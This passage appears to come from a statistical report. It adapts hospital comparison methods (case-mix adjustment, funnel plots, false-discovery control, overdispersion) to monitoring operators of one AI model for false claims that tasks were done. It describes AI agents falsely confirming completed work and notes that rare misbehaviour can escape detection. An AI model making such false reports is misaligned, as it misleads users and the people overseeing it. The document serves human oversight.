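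A real fault that affected only short tasks would produce the same pattern, and the high O/E ratio would then be correct. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can separate these explanations and recommend "detective work" instead. For D, this takes little work. About 16% of the conversations logged as short are really long, so someone who read 100 of them would expect to find about 16 with the wrong label.

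It also helps to plot the observed and expected counts (O and E) separately over time. Mohammed and Stevens (2013) did this in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* for an English hospital trust whose death ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. They found that observed deaths had been steady. Expected deaths must therefore have fallen, which suggests examining the patients' recorded risk.

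Wrong labels can also make an operator look better than it is. An operator with 80 false claims and the usual 20% of long tasks could label 40% of its tasks as long. Its figures would then be identical to A's, and its Z-score would fall from 3.75 to 0.57. AHRQ's *Where does risk adjusted mortality fit* reports that some Canadian hospitals improved their ratios from above 100 to below 100 within a year just by recoding patients as palliative. The obvious protection is to have one party, such as the developer, label every operator's tasks with the same classifier.

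### Which characteristics to adjust for

Mohammed and colleagues suggest spotting unsafe variables by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would not change, but the number of diagnoses on file might. For a conversation with an AI agent, the language of the user's first message passes this test. The task the user asks for also passes if one classifier labels it for all operators, but an operator's own "complexity" tag does not.

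Even conversations may not be comparable between operators. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* examines whether admissions are comparable between two hospitals if one admits the same patient more often. Similarly, one operator may start a new conversation for each request, while another keeps a customer in a single thread for a week. The second will have longer conversations and more false claims in each, even if its agent is no worse.

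The rule about different hospitals is not enough by itself, because a characteristic used for adjustment also has to be fixed before the model acts. Adjusting for conversation length is the most tempting mistake. Suppose an operator with the usual mix of tasks has a broken refund tool, which doubles its false claims from 50 to 100. The tool also causes retries and complaints that lengthen 2,000 conversations that would otherwise have been short. If the analyst measures length from the finished transcript, the operator has 6,000 short and 4,000 long conversations and an expected count of 75. Its Z-score is then 2.7, whereas adjusting for the tasks users brought would give 5.9. The score is lower because the adjustment treats the conversations lengthened by the fault as part of the operator's normal mix. AHRQ's article raises the medical equivalent, a patient who becomes "palliative" because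 of a terrible medical error.

The number of times a customer has been in touch before is known when the conversation begins, but misbehaviour can still affect it, because an earlier false claim may have led the customer to get in touch again. Similarly, English hospital ratios adjust for a patient's emergency admissions in the previous year, some of which the hospital could have caused by discharging the patient too early.

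Good records make it easier to separate causes from consequences. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for recording each use of an AI model in medicine. The first message, sent when the model starts work, includes the inputs, and later messages add outputs, outcomes and feedback. An analyst who used only the first message for case-mix would avoid the mistake with the refund tool. Noori and colleagues tried the format in four clinical projects, one of which produced 2.9 million records, so the approach is practical at a fairly large scale.

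Adjusting for user population is legitimate, but it can hide faults in the model. If the model makes more false claims in Turkish than in English, an operator with many Turkish-speaking customers should not look careless as a result. But after the adjustment, the extra false claims no longer raise any operator's ratio, even though Turkish speakers still receive them. The same happens with any fault in the model that varies with case-mix. Publishing the reference rates by task and language would keep these faults visible.

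### Should the operator's instructions count as case-mix?

An operator's standing instructions are the hardest case, because they are both part of the model's input and part of what the operator has built.

A developer has good reasons to adjust for an operator's instructions. In Noori and colleagues' format they count as "inputs", together with the user's request. If the purpose is to find a host that has damaged the model, an operator that stands out only because its instructions are unusually demanding is a false positive. Some instructions are also a normal part of the operator's business. A pharmacy's agent may have to confirm a customer's identity and check for drug interactions, and it could falsely claim to have done either, so it seems unfair to compare it without adjustment to an agent that tracks parcels.

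The objection to adjusting for instructions is that the operator chooses them, much as a hospital chooses its treatment policy, and a badly written instruction is one of the main local faults that a comparison should find. An operator with the usual mix of work might have 80 false claims against an expected 50. Its instructions include a sentence telling the agent to confirm that the request is complete before closing the conversation. Thirty other operators use the same sentence, and their false-claim rate is 0.75%. Adjusting for the sentence raises the expected count to 75, and the Z-score falls from 3.75 to 0.57. The operator no longer stands out, although its customers receive as many false confirmations as before and the sentence may well be the cause. If every operator has unique instructions, full adjustment becomes circular, because each operator is its own reference group, the expected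 count E equals the observed count O, and every ratio is 1.

The objection seems stronger when the aim is to screen operators. Mohammed and colleagues judged it unsafe to adjust for emergency admission because it partly reflects a hospital's policy, and an operator's instructions are entirely policy. A better solution to the pharmacy's problem is to adjust for the task ("refill a prescription") and compare the pharmacy with other operators doing the same task. Afterwards, an analyst could calculate a second expected count that includes a few broad features of the instructions, and see whether the excess disappears. If it does, those features are a possible cause, which the investigator can test by changing the relevant instruction. If the excess remains, the tools, the host or the inputs become more likely causes.

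### One sepsis model in many hospitals

The closest real parallel to one model with many operators is a predictive AI model sold by Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals have used it, and its accuracy has varied a good deal between them.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined why the model's performance varied across nine hospitals in one network. The study used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This may be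 because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. That would be a case-mix effect, although nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of three characteristics that probably occur together.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its measure of accuracy, the c-statistic or AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The c-statistic ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Catching 60% of cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

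Several of Wong and colleagues' explanations are differences in case-mix. The model did better where more of the sepsis began outside the hospital, and worse at the two specialist centres with the most complex patients. Differences in routine may also have mattered, because the model is unreliable during the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they do one. The share of sepsis cases excluded for this reason ranged from 9.8% to 30.1%. Each of the four health systems had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so they were not running exactly the same model. The study does not show how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

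Large gaps are not inevitable. Another model, SepsisWatch, had c-statistics between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites of one community health system.

### Separating case-mix from model failure

The c-statistic depends on how varied the patients are as well as on how well the model works, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In the false-claim example, suppose we use task length to predict false claims. In the whole group, 60% of the conversations with a false claim are long, compared with about 20% of the others, so the c-statistic is 0.70. At an operator where only 2% of tasks are long, the figures are 11% and 2%, and the c-statistic is 0.54. The reference rates are equally correct in both cases, and the c-statistic is lower at this operator only because its tasks vary so little in length.

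Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, therefore recommend checking how similar the new patients are to the original ones before interpreting a model's accuracy. The study tests whether the result can be reproduced if the patients are similar, and whether the model can be transported to another kind of population if they differ. Even a similar case-mix does not guarantee accurate expected counts. In one of the three validation studies they examined, the case-mix was similar and the model ranked patients adequately (c-statistic 0.78), but the odds of the outcome were about 40% lower than predicted.

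*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a benchmark that divides the change in accuracy into two parts. This benchmark, the model-based c-statistic, is the c-statistic that the model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. Any difference between the original c-statistic and the benchmark comes from case-mix, and any difference between the benchmark and the observed c-statistic suggests that the model fits the new patients poorly. In the example, the benchmark for the operator with few long tasks is 0.54. An observed value of 0.54 would be no cause for concern, but 0.50 would mean that task length no longer predicted false claims there.

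De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues try to make the same separation in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* by standardising patients to a target population.

The calibration slope is a more direct check. An analyst calculates it by regressing the actual outcomes at one site on the model's predicted log-odds. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* explains that a slope of 1 means the model's coefficients are valid on average at that site. A slope below 1 means the predictors are more weakly linked to the outcome there, as happens when records are careless.

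Machine-learning researchers describe the constant-risk assumption in different terms. They call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" if the inputs' relation to the outcome stays the same, and they call a change in that relation "concept drift". Case-mix adjustment deals only with covariate shift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that the assumption of a constant relation typically cannot be verified in practice without an explicit test.

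It often seems to fail. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared departments within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, against 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association, so these percentages may overstate the contrast. Still, in some departments, certain standard indicators of infection did not distinguish septic patients from others at all.

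None of these clinical methods transfers directly to an operator's chat agent, because a language model does not supply a probability that its next answer will be false. An analyst can instead check the regression that produces the expected counts. Its calibration slope at D would be about 0.7, because D's "short" tasks include many long ones. But with 50 false claims the slope has a standard error of about 0.2, and D would need roughly four months of data for the slope to be three standard errors below 1. Smaller operators would need years of data, so for them reading a sample of conversations is the better check. Sending identical requests to every host avoids the case-mix problem for whatever those requests cover.

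## Funnel plots: when is one operator an outlier?

After case-mix adjustment, every operator has an observed count, an expected count and a ratio of the two. With a funnel plot, an analyst can use these numbers to find the operators, if any, that differ from a standard by more than chance would explain. The analyst could instead rank the operators by ratio and investigate the worst, but statisticians have long objected to such rankings, which the British call league tables, of hospitals, schools and surgeons.

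### Why ranked tables mislead

O/E ratios are not strictly comparable between operators that do different work, but ranks would be unreliable even if all operators did identical work. Suppose 199 ordinary operators each have an expected count of 50, and a 200th makes false claims 20% more often, so its count averages 60. In about 95% of months, its count will be between 45 and 75. With a count of 75 it would probably rank first, and with a count of 45 it would rank around 150th.

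Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, measured how uncertain real ranks are. They used data on 17 surgeons in New York State whose risk-adjusted death rates after heart bypass operations ranged from 1.04% to 5.45%. They simulated thousands of sets of true death rates compatible with the data, ranked the surgeons in each set, and recorded the range of ranks each surgeon received. They could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the top or bottom half of the list. The number fell to two when they used a model that pulled uncertain estimates towards the average.

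Other researchers had noticed that 46% of the state's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year, and blamed poor risk adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable when people with broadly similar performance are ranked. Schools were also hard to rank, with about two-thirds of possible pairs statistically indistinguishable even after adjustment for pupils' earlier exam results. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would use rankings to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for further study, but not to judge them.

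Overall ratings have similar problems. Understanding Uncertainty's *Can you rank hospitals like football teams?* describes how one guide listed St Helens and Knowsley, an English hospital trust, among the country's least safe while the official regulator rated its services "Excellent". The bad rating was largely due to missing data on safety reporting. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge once dropped from three stars to two because the number of its 417 junior doctors who had signed up to a deal on working hours was four short of the requirement.

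### Building the plot

Spiegelhalter, in *Funnel plots for institutional comparison* (2002), was responding to a suggestion by Mohammed and colleagues that control charts from industry could replace league tables. They had plotted the number of events against the number of cases on a square-root scale, which Spiegelhalter considered unintuitive because it obscured the event rates. A funnel plot shows the rates or ratios directly. For O/E ratios, the steps are:

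1. Plot each operator as a dot, with its expected count E on the horizontal axis and its O/E ratio on the vertical axis.
2. Draw a horizontal line at the standard, which is 1 if the standard is the group average.
3. For each value of E, calculate the range that would contain 95% of the results from an operator that exactly met the standard. Draw the ends of these ranges as two curves, and draw two more for 99.8%.
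4. Look for dots outside the curves.

These curves, called control limits, are at roughly 1 ± 2/√E and 1 ± 3/√E, because the standard error of an O/E ratio is 1/√E. They are far apart on the left, where operators have little data, and converge towards the right, forming the funnel that gives the plot its name. An analyst can draw them before seeing the operators' results, because they depend only on the standard and on E.

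The limits below are based on the square-root Z-score from the case-mix calculations. They are (1 ± k/(2√E))², with k = 1.96 for the 95% limits and 3.09 for the 99.8% limits.

| Expected count | Conversations at a rate of 0.5% | 95% limits for O/E | 99.8% limits for O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.09 to 2.87 | 0 to 4.38 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.48 to 1.72 | 0.26 to 2.22 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 0.61 to 1.48 |
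| 500 | 100,000 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.14 |

If the operators need no case-mix adjustment, the analyst can plot the raw rates instead, with the number of conversations on the horizontal axis.

### Z-scores and the square root

For a ratio, the simplest Z-score is:

Z = (O − E) / √E

For a proportion, with r outcomes in n conversations and a standard of p, it is:

Z = (r/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

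Both formulas use the standard error the operator would have if it met the standard, not the one calculated from its own results. This choice can change whether an operator is flagged as an outlier. With 65 false claims against an expected 50, the standard error is √50, or 7.1, and Z is 2.1, outside the 95% limits. Using the operator's own count gives a standard error of √65, or 8.1, and a Z of 1.9, inside the limits. Spiegelhalter points out that this is why a hospital's confidence interval can just include the standard even when the hospital fails a proper test against it.

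The simple formula for ratios also treats high and low counts unevenly. Spiegelhalter compares two hospital trusts, each with four expected adverse events. One has a single event, a quarter of the expected number, and the other has 16, four times as many as expected. The exact Poisson values in the last row are added here for comparison.

| Method | Z for O = 1 | Z for O = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| (O − E)/√E | −1.5 | 6 |
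| Logarithm: √E × log(O/E) | −2.77 | 2.77 |
| Square root: 2(√O − √E) | −2 | 4 |
| Exact Poisson probability | −1.3 | 4.4 |

The untransformed formula exaggerates how unusual the high count is. The logarithm treats both counts as equally unusual, although 16 events are much harder to attribute to chance than one, and it cannot be calculated for a trust with no events. The square root is a compromise that overstates how unusual the low count is but comes closest for the high count, which matters more when the aim is to find misbehaviour. Spiegelhalter found it robust across a wide range of real hospital data.

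For proportions, the corresponding transformation uses the inverse sine:

Z = 2√n [sin⁻¹√(r/n) − sin⁻¹√p]

With 75 false claims in 10,000 conversations and a standard of 0.5%, this gives 3.19. The square-root formula gives 3.18 for the same operator, so the choice between counts and proportions makes little difference for rare outcomes.

All these formulas are approximations, because false claims come in whole numbers. If ten false claims are expected, the probability of seeing more than 16 by chance is 2.7%, and the probability of seeing more than 17 is 1.4%, so no limit can have an error rate of exactly 2.5%. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, calculated the true error rates of three kinds of limit. For expected counts up to 50, the median probability that a unit with nothing wrong would lie above the upper 95% limit was 3.0%, 1.2% or 2.0%,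 depending on the method. The simple limits, E ± k√E, did worst at the upper 99.8% limit, where some small units had a 1.3% probability of a false alarm instead of the intended 0.1%.

Seaton and Manktelow recommend prediction limits, which come directly from the Poisson distribution. These limits describe what data to expect given a known rate, as a funnel should, whereas a confidence interval describes what an operator's true rate might be given its data. Drawing smooth curves between whole-number counts requires interpolation, and *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) compares three ways to do it.

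### Operators A and B on the plot

In the case-mix example, operator A had 80 false claims and operator B had 60, each in 10,000 conversations. Before adjustment, both have an expected count of 50, where the upper limits on the ratio are 1.30 and 1.48. A's ratio is 1.6, well outside the funnel, and B's is 1.2, inside it.

Adjustment moves the dots sideways as well as up or down. A's long tasks raise its expected count to 75, so its dot moves right and falls to 1.07, close to the line. B's expected count drops to 37.5, so its dot moves left and rises to 1.6. The funnel is wider there, with upper limits of 1.35 and 1.57, so B is only just outside the 99.8% limit. Before adjustment, A had the same ratio but was far beyond that limit, because its expected count was higher than B's is now and the funnel is narrower at higher counts.

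### What an outlier is

An outlier is an operator whose result would be very unlikely if the operator met the standard. Many hospital audits use two levels of outlier. A unit with a bad result outside the 95% limits is usually called an "alert", and one outside the 99.8% limits is called an "alarm" (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023, *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*).

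Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model* (2011), distinguish outliers from extremes. The member of a group with the highest rate is an extreme, but it is an outlier only if its rate is outside the range that the statistical model allows. They object to studies that flag hospitals for being probably worse than average. With enough data, nearly every hospital can be identified as above or below average, so this rule would flag about half of them if the rates are spread evenly around the average.

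Shahian and Normand (2015), in *What is a performance outlier?*, explain that a hospital's expected count is what would have happened to its patients at an imaginary average hospital. An outlier therefore differs from that average, but not necessarily from any other real hospital. They were commenting on a study by Paddock and colleagues of an American government website that sorts hospitals into three tiers. For every hospital in the bottom tier, the study found at least one in the middle tier whose performance was statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, two AI operators can be indistinguishable from each other even when only one is an outlier. Suppose each has an expected count of 50 false claims, and one has 76 while the other has 72. Only the first is above the upper 99.8% limit, but the difference of four between them could easily be due to chance.

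An operator can also be an outlier without performing poorly. The excess may come from a stricter judge or careless labels, so a flag should lead to an investigation, not a penalty. The excess may also be real but too small to matter. For example, an operator with 5,250 false claims in a million conversations, where 5,000 were expected, has a Z-score of 3.5, although its rate is 0.525% instead of 0.5%.

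Conversely, a poor performer can stay inside the funnel. Suppose an operator would produce 50 false claims a month at the average rate, but its true rate is 30% higher. It will exceed the upper 99.8% limit in only about one month in eight. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, found this problem in Dutch intensive care. They examined 759,498 admissions to 88 units over 11 years. Of the 877 annual results, only four were above the upper 99.8% limit, which the registry had widened to allow for ordinary differences between units.

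Termorshuizen and colleagues then looked only at results inside the narrower 95% limits and still found differences between units. If two patients with the same risk went to two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically about 13% higher in the worse one. Including the results between the two sets of limits raised the figure to about 20%. Some units were in the upper part of the funnel year after year without ever crossing the outer limit. The researchers did not investigate why, and they caution that persistently high mortality does not necessarily mean poor care. Still, a dot inside the funnel is weak evidence that an operator is average, and monitoring over time can detect a persistent excess that is not visible in a single month's results.

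Whether an operator near the edge of the funnel counts as an outlier can also depend on the choice between reasonable statistical models. Pavlou and colleagues applied three methods to audits of heart procedures in England and Wales, each of which allowed for ordinary differences between hospitals. Among 41 hospitals that did heart surgery, three were outliers under at least one method, but only one was an outlier under all three. Among 88 hospitals that opened blocked arteries without surgery, seven were outliers under at least one method and two under all three. The methods' p-values were generally similar, so much of the disagreement was probably about hospitals close to a limit.

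### A group average or a fixed target?

The standard so far has been the group's own average, but an external target can be used instead. Suppose the developer decides that the false-claim rate should be at most 0.3% for the usual mix of work. An ordinary operator with 10,000 conversations then has a target of 30 false claims but will average 50. In any month, about half of such operators would be above the upper 99.8% limit, and nearly nine in ten would be above the upper 95% limit. The same operators would look normal on a funnel plot centred on the group average, so a fixed target can expose a fault that all the operators share.

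However, a target can be badly chosen, as happened in the English campaign against MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection. In 2004 the government set each hospital trust a target for annual cases, based on the trust's own count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before the baseline year, but only 23 in the baseline year. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and it missed its target in three of those four years. The low baseline was probably luck. An operator whose target came from one unusually quiet month would have the same problem, and several months of data would make a fairer baseline.

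Chance also affects whether an operator meets a target, so the regulator allowed some tolerance. It rated a trust as underachieving only if its count was more than one standard deviation above the target, and as failing only if it was more than three above it. Spiegelhalter defends this tolerance on the grounds that a target should concern the underlying risk to patients, which one year's case count measures imperfectly.

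A funnel plot for false claims needs a target rate above zero, even though the ideal rate is zero. With a target of zero, the expected count is also zero, so the limits coincide with the target line and a single false claim makes any operator an outlier. The target has to be a rate that the developer and operators are willing to tolerate for now.

### Two hundred operators, twenty outcomes

Even if all 200 operators meet the standard, about ten (5%) will fall outside the 95% limits each month, half of them on the bad side. At the 99.8% limits, false alarms drop to an average of 0.4 a month, again with half on the bad side.

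False alarms become harder to manage as the analyst tracks more outcomes. With 20 outcomes for each operator, there are 4,000 comparisons a month. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the operator exactly meets the standard. If the analyst flags every p-value below 0.001, which corresponds to the upper 99.8% limit, there will be about four false alarms a month, or 48 a year. When outcomes tend to occur together, the false alarms cluster, but the average stays the same.

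Funnel plots of real data usually show a mixture of chance and real differences. Spiegelhalter plots the change in MRSA rates at 168 trusts between 2006–07 and 2007–08, using the overall change, a fall of 30%, as the standard. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95% limits, where chance alone would put 8.4. So perhaps half of the 16 were outside by chance, but the plot cannot show which ones. Three trusts were outside the 99.8% limits, where chance would put about 0.3, so those three deserve more suspicion.

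A plot from *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots* shows why it helps to draw both 95% and 99.8% limits. In 2009–2014, ten of 176 hospitals were outside the 95% limits, only slightly more than the 8.8 expected by chance. But seven of those ten were also outside the 99.8% limits, where fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Looser limits produce more false alarms. HealthGrades, an American company that rates hospitals, used 90% limits. It gave one star to hospitals significantly worse than expected and five stars to those significantly better, and reported that 10% to 15% of hospitals got one star and a similar share got five. If every hospital were average, 5% would still get one star and 5% would get five. Spiegelhalter therefore estimates that between a third and a half of the hospitals given one or five stars were false positives.

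### Controlling the false discovery rate

One response is to make the limits so strict that even a single false alarm is unlikely. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% across 4,000 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.05/4,000, or 0.0000125, which corresponds to a Z-score of about 4.2. Many real faults would then go unnoticed. Spiegelhalter considers trying to avoid even one false alarm the wrong aim for surveillance, where some units really will have problems. He prefers to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged units that are false alarms.

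Jones, Ohlssen and Spiegelhalter showed in 2008 how to set funnel limits this way, using a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg had published in 1995. For a false discovery rate of 10% among 200 operators and one outcome, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each operator.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.10/200, the next with 2 × 0.10/200, and so on.
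4. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its threshold.
5. Flag that operator and every operator above it in the list.

Here are six invented p-values, the smallest in a group of 200.

| Position | P-value | Threshold | Below threshold? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes | Yes |
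| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.0030 | No | No |

If none of the later p-values is below its threshold, the procedure flags four operators. A fixed limit of 0.001 would flag two, and the upper 95% limit would flag at least six. The 10% is an average over repeated use, so it doesn't guarantee anything about these four.

The third-ranked operator is flagged although its p-value is above its own threshold. If the fourth operator's p-value had been 0.0025, neither would have been flagged, and the third could reasonably ask why its status depends on another operator's result. Spiegelhalter acknowledges that moving thresholds are hard to justify to a general audience. In the English surveillance system, a false discovery rate of 10% usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so the regulator adopted that value.

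The same threshold may not suit AI operators. With 4,000 comparisons and four false alarms a month, the false discovery rate is 10% only if there are also about 36 genuine alarms. If there are ten, nearly 30% of the alarms are false. A developer could start with the full procedure and set a fixed threshold after seeing several months of results.

Both approaches assume that blameless operators have exactly the same underlying rate after adjustment. Often their rates differ, and then no correction for multiple testing is enough. For example, *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* plots lengths of stay in 54 Arizona hospitals, and 25 of them fall outside the ordinary limits. The usual remedy is to widen the limits.

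### How much data does it take?

Strict limits reduce false alarms but also make real faults harder to detect. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a fault of a given size. On the square-root scale, an operator whose true rate is R times the standard has an average Z-score of about 2√E(√R − 1). To be above the upper 99.8% limit 80% of the time, this average must exceed 3.09 by another 0.84:

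2√E(√R − 1) = 3.93

For a doubled rate (R = 2), the expected count must be about 22. The rarer the outcome, the more conversations it takes to reach that count.

| True rate compared with the standard | Expected count needed | Conversations if the standard is 0.5% | Conversations if the standard is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 424 | 85,000 | 42 million |
| 1.5 times | 76 | 15,000 | 7.6 million |
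| 2 times | 22 | 4,500 | 2.2 million |
| 3 times | 7 | 1,400 | 720,000 |

An average operator, with 10,000 conversations a month, has plenty of data to reveal a doubled rate of false claims, but not enough to reveal a 50% increase reliably in one month. For a small operator with 400 conversations and an expected count of 2, even a doubled rate would exceed the upper 99.8% limit in only about 2% of months.

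A doubled rate is much harder to detect when the outcome is rare. If the outcome occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, all 200 operators together would have about 20 a month, and the average operator would need nearly 19 years to accumulate enough conversations to detect the doubling. The worst kinds of misbehaviour may well be this rare, so a funnel plot with no outliers provides almost no reassurance about them.

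Small numbers also make surgical death rates hard to interpret. Dimick and colleagues (2004) calculated how many operations a hospital must perform to reliably detect a doubling of its death rate. The minimum was 219 for heart bypass surgery and 2,668 for hip replacement, which few patients die from. About 90% of hospitals performed enough bypass operations, but only 33% performed enough craniotomies (operations that open the skull), 8% enough repairs of the abdominal aorta, and fewer than 1% enough hip replacements. They concluded that, apart from bypass surgery, hospitals did not perform these operations often enough for death rates to be a fair measure of their quality.

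Looser limits reduce the amount of data needed. At the upper 95% limit, an expected count of about 11 is enough to detect a doubled rate with 80% power, but 200 blameless operators would produce about five false alarms a month. Shahian and Normand say that no level of certainty is correct for every purpose, because it depends on how harmful it is to miss a bad unit or wrongly accuse a good one. The looser limits may be worthwhile if a flag only means that someone reads 50 conversations, but they would be hard to defend if a flag meant public exposure or the loss of access to the model.

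Analysts can also collect data for longer or combine units, as hospital researchers do when they judge whole hospitals instead of individual surgeons. For AI operators, combining makes most sense when the units share a possible cause. If 100 average operators use the same host, their combined expected count of the 1-in-100,000 outcome is ten a month. If analysts already knew the normal rate, they could detect that the host had doubled it with a little over two months of data, but a fault at just one of the 100 operators would be hidden in the total. A single operator with an expected count of 0.1 would need three such outcomes in one month to exceed the upper 99.8% limit, so if the outcome is serious, investigating the first makes more sense than waiting for two more.

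## Overdispersion and shrinkage: how much difference is normal?

Ordinary differences between units can put most of a group outside the funnel. In English figures from the early 2000s on emergency readmissions within 30 days of discharge, most hospitals lay outside the 99.8% limits, where chance alone would put one in 500. When the health regulator graded hospitals in a similar way in 2003, too many ended up in the top and bottom bands for readmissions.

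Overdispersion means that units, such as hospitals, differ more than chance within each unit would produce. A test that allows only for chance can then flag most hospitals as abnormal, which makes little sense. If AI operators also show overdispersion, an analyst has to decide how much difference to accept as normal before calling any of them an outlier.

### Where the extra spread comes from

Spiegelhalter lists four causes of overdispersion, and each has a counterpart among operators. One is high volume, because with enough conversations even a trivial difference between operators is statistically significant.

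Policy choices are another cause, because some measures mostly reflect what an organisation has decided to do. If one company's agent hands every refund request to a human and another's handles them all itself, their hand-over rates will differ widely for reasons that have almost nothing to do with chance.

Poor case-mix adjustment also adds spread, because differences in operators' work that the analyst missed remain in the results. The remaining cause is real differences in quality, such as those produced by a broken refund tool or a careless instruction. The comparison is meant to find these differences, but the analyst can't tell from the amount of overdispersion how much of it they cause.

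Conversations at the same operator also tend to turn out alike. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) notes that patients in one hospital have more similar outcomes than the same patients would have if they went to different hospitals. One sentence in an operator's standing instructions can affect every conversation. A returning user may receive the same false answer several times, and agents that work together may copy each other's misbehaviour.

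Even a tiny correlation matters when there are many conversations. If any two conversations at an operator have a correlation of ρ, the variance of its count over n conversations is larger than chance predicts by a factor of:

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.0002, the factor is 3 for an operator with 10,000 conversations and 41 for one with 200,000. By contrast, the multiple admission factor described earlier is the same for small and large operators if customers return equally often everywhere, because new customers bring new evidence. More conversations don't dilute the effect of a shared instruction in the same way.

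### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to drop the measure on the grounds that nobody understands what drives it, but some outcomes, probably including false claims, are too important to drop.

Improving the adjustment is preferable where it works, but the adjustment for the English readmissions was already complex, and there was little reason to think that refining it would help. Comparing hospitals only with others of the same type didn't help much either. Readmission rates at specialist hospitals ranged from 2.2% at a cancer hospital to 8.1% at a women's hospital that may have readmitted patients freely as a matter of policy. Grouping operators by industry would fail in the same way if banks differ from one another as much as they differ from airlines.

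An analyst can also replace the single standard with an acceptable range, such as 5% to 6% for readmissions when the national rate is 5.5%. The analyst then tests any hospital outside the range against the nearer end. This method is easy to explain, but the choice of range is somewhat arbitrary.

The other two remedies estimate the extra spread from the data and widen the limits to match. The multiplicative method treats chance variation as larger than the formulas predict, by a factor φ. For k operators with Z-scores Z:

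φ = Σ Z² / k

Adjusted Z = Z / √φ

If chance explains everything, φ is about 1. The additive method assumes instead that ordinary operators have slightly different underlying levels, which vary around the standard with variance τ². If y is the operator's result, t the standard and s the standard error:

Adjusted Z = (y − t) / √(s² + τ²)

A common estimate of τ² is:

τ² = [Σ Z² − (k − 1)] / [Σ w − (Σ w²) / (Σ w)], where w = 1/s²

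If this estimate is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero. On the square-root scale, y is √(O/E), t is 1 and s is 1/(2√E).

When all operators have the same expected count, the two methods are equivalent. If that count is 50 false claims and φ is 3, then τ is 0.10 and both methods give an upper 99.8% limit of 1.90 for the O/E ratio. The methods differ when operators vary in size, as these upper 99.8% limits show.

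| Expected count | Chance only | φ = 3 | τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 | 3.41 | 2.49 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 500 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.73 |
| 5,000 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.72 |

With φ, the funnel keeps narrowing as operators get larger, whereas with τ its sides soon become almost parallel. φ therefore suits extra variation caused by returning users, while τ suits variation caused by shared instructions and other lasting differences between operators.

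It is hard to tell from one month's data which method is right. Spiegelhalter generally recommends the additive one, because real funnels often don't narrow for large hospitals and hospitals with high results tend to stay high. The choice can determine whether a failing hospital is flagged. In English data on emergency admissions from 2006, Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where investigators later found serious failings, was above the upper 99.8% limit with the additive method but not with the multiplicative one.

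England's official hospital death indicator uses funnel plots with an allowance for overdispersion. The University of Cambridge describes this allowance as "permissible variability" that compensates for the limits of risk adjustment.

### Keeping outliers from hiding themselves

Both estimates have a weakness, because a very bad operator increases φ and τ² and so widens the limits that should catch it. Suppose ten operators have these Z-scores:

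−2.4, −1.8, −1.2, −0.6, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 9.0

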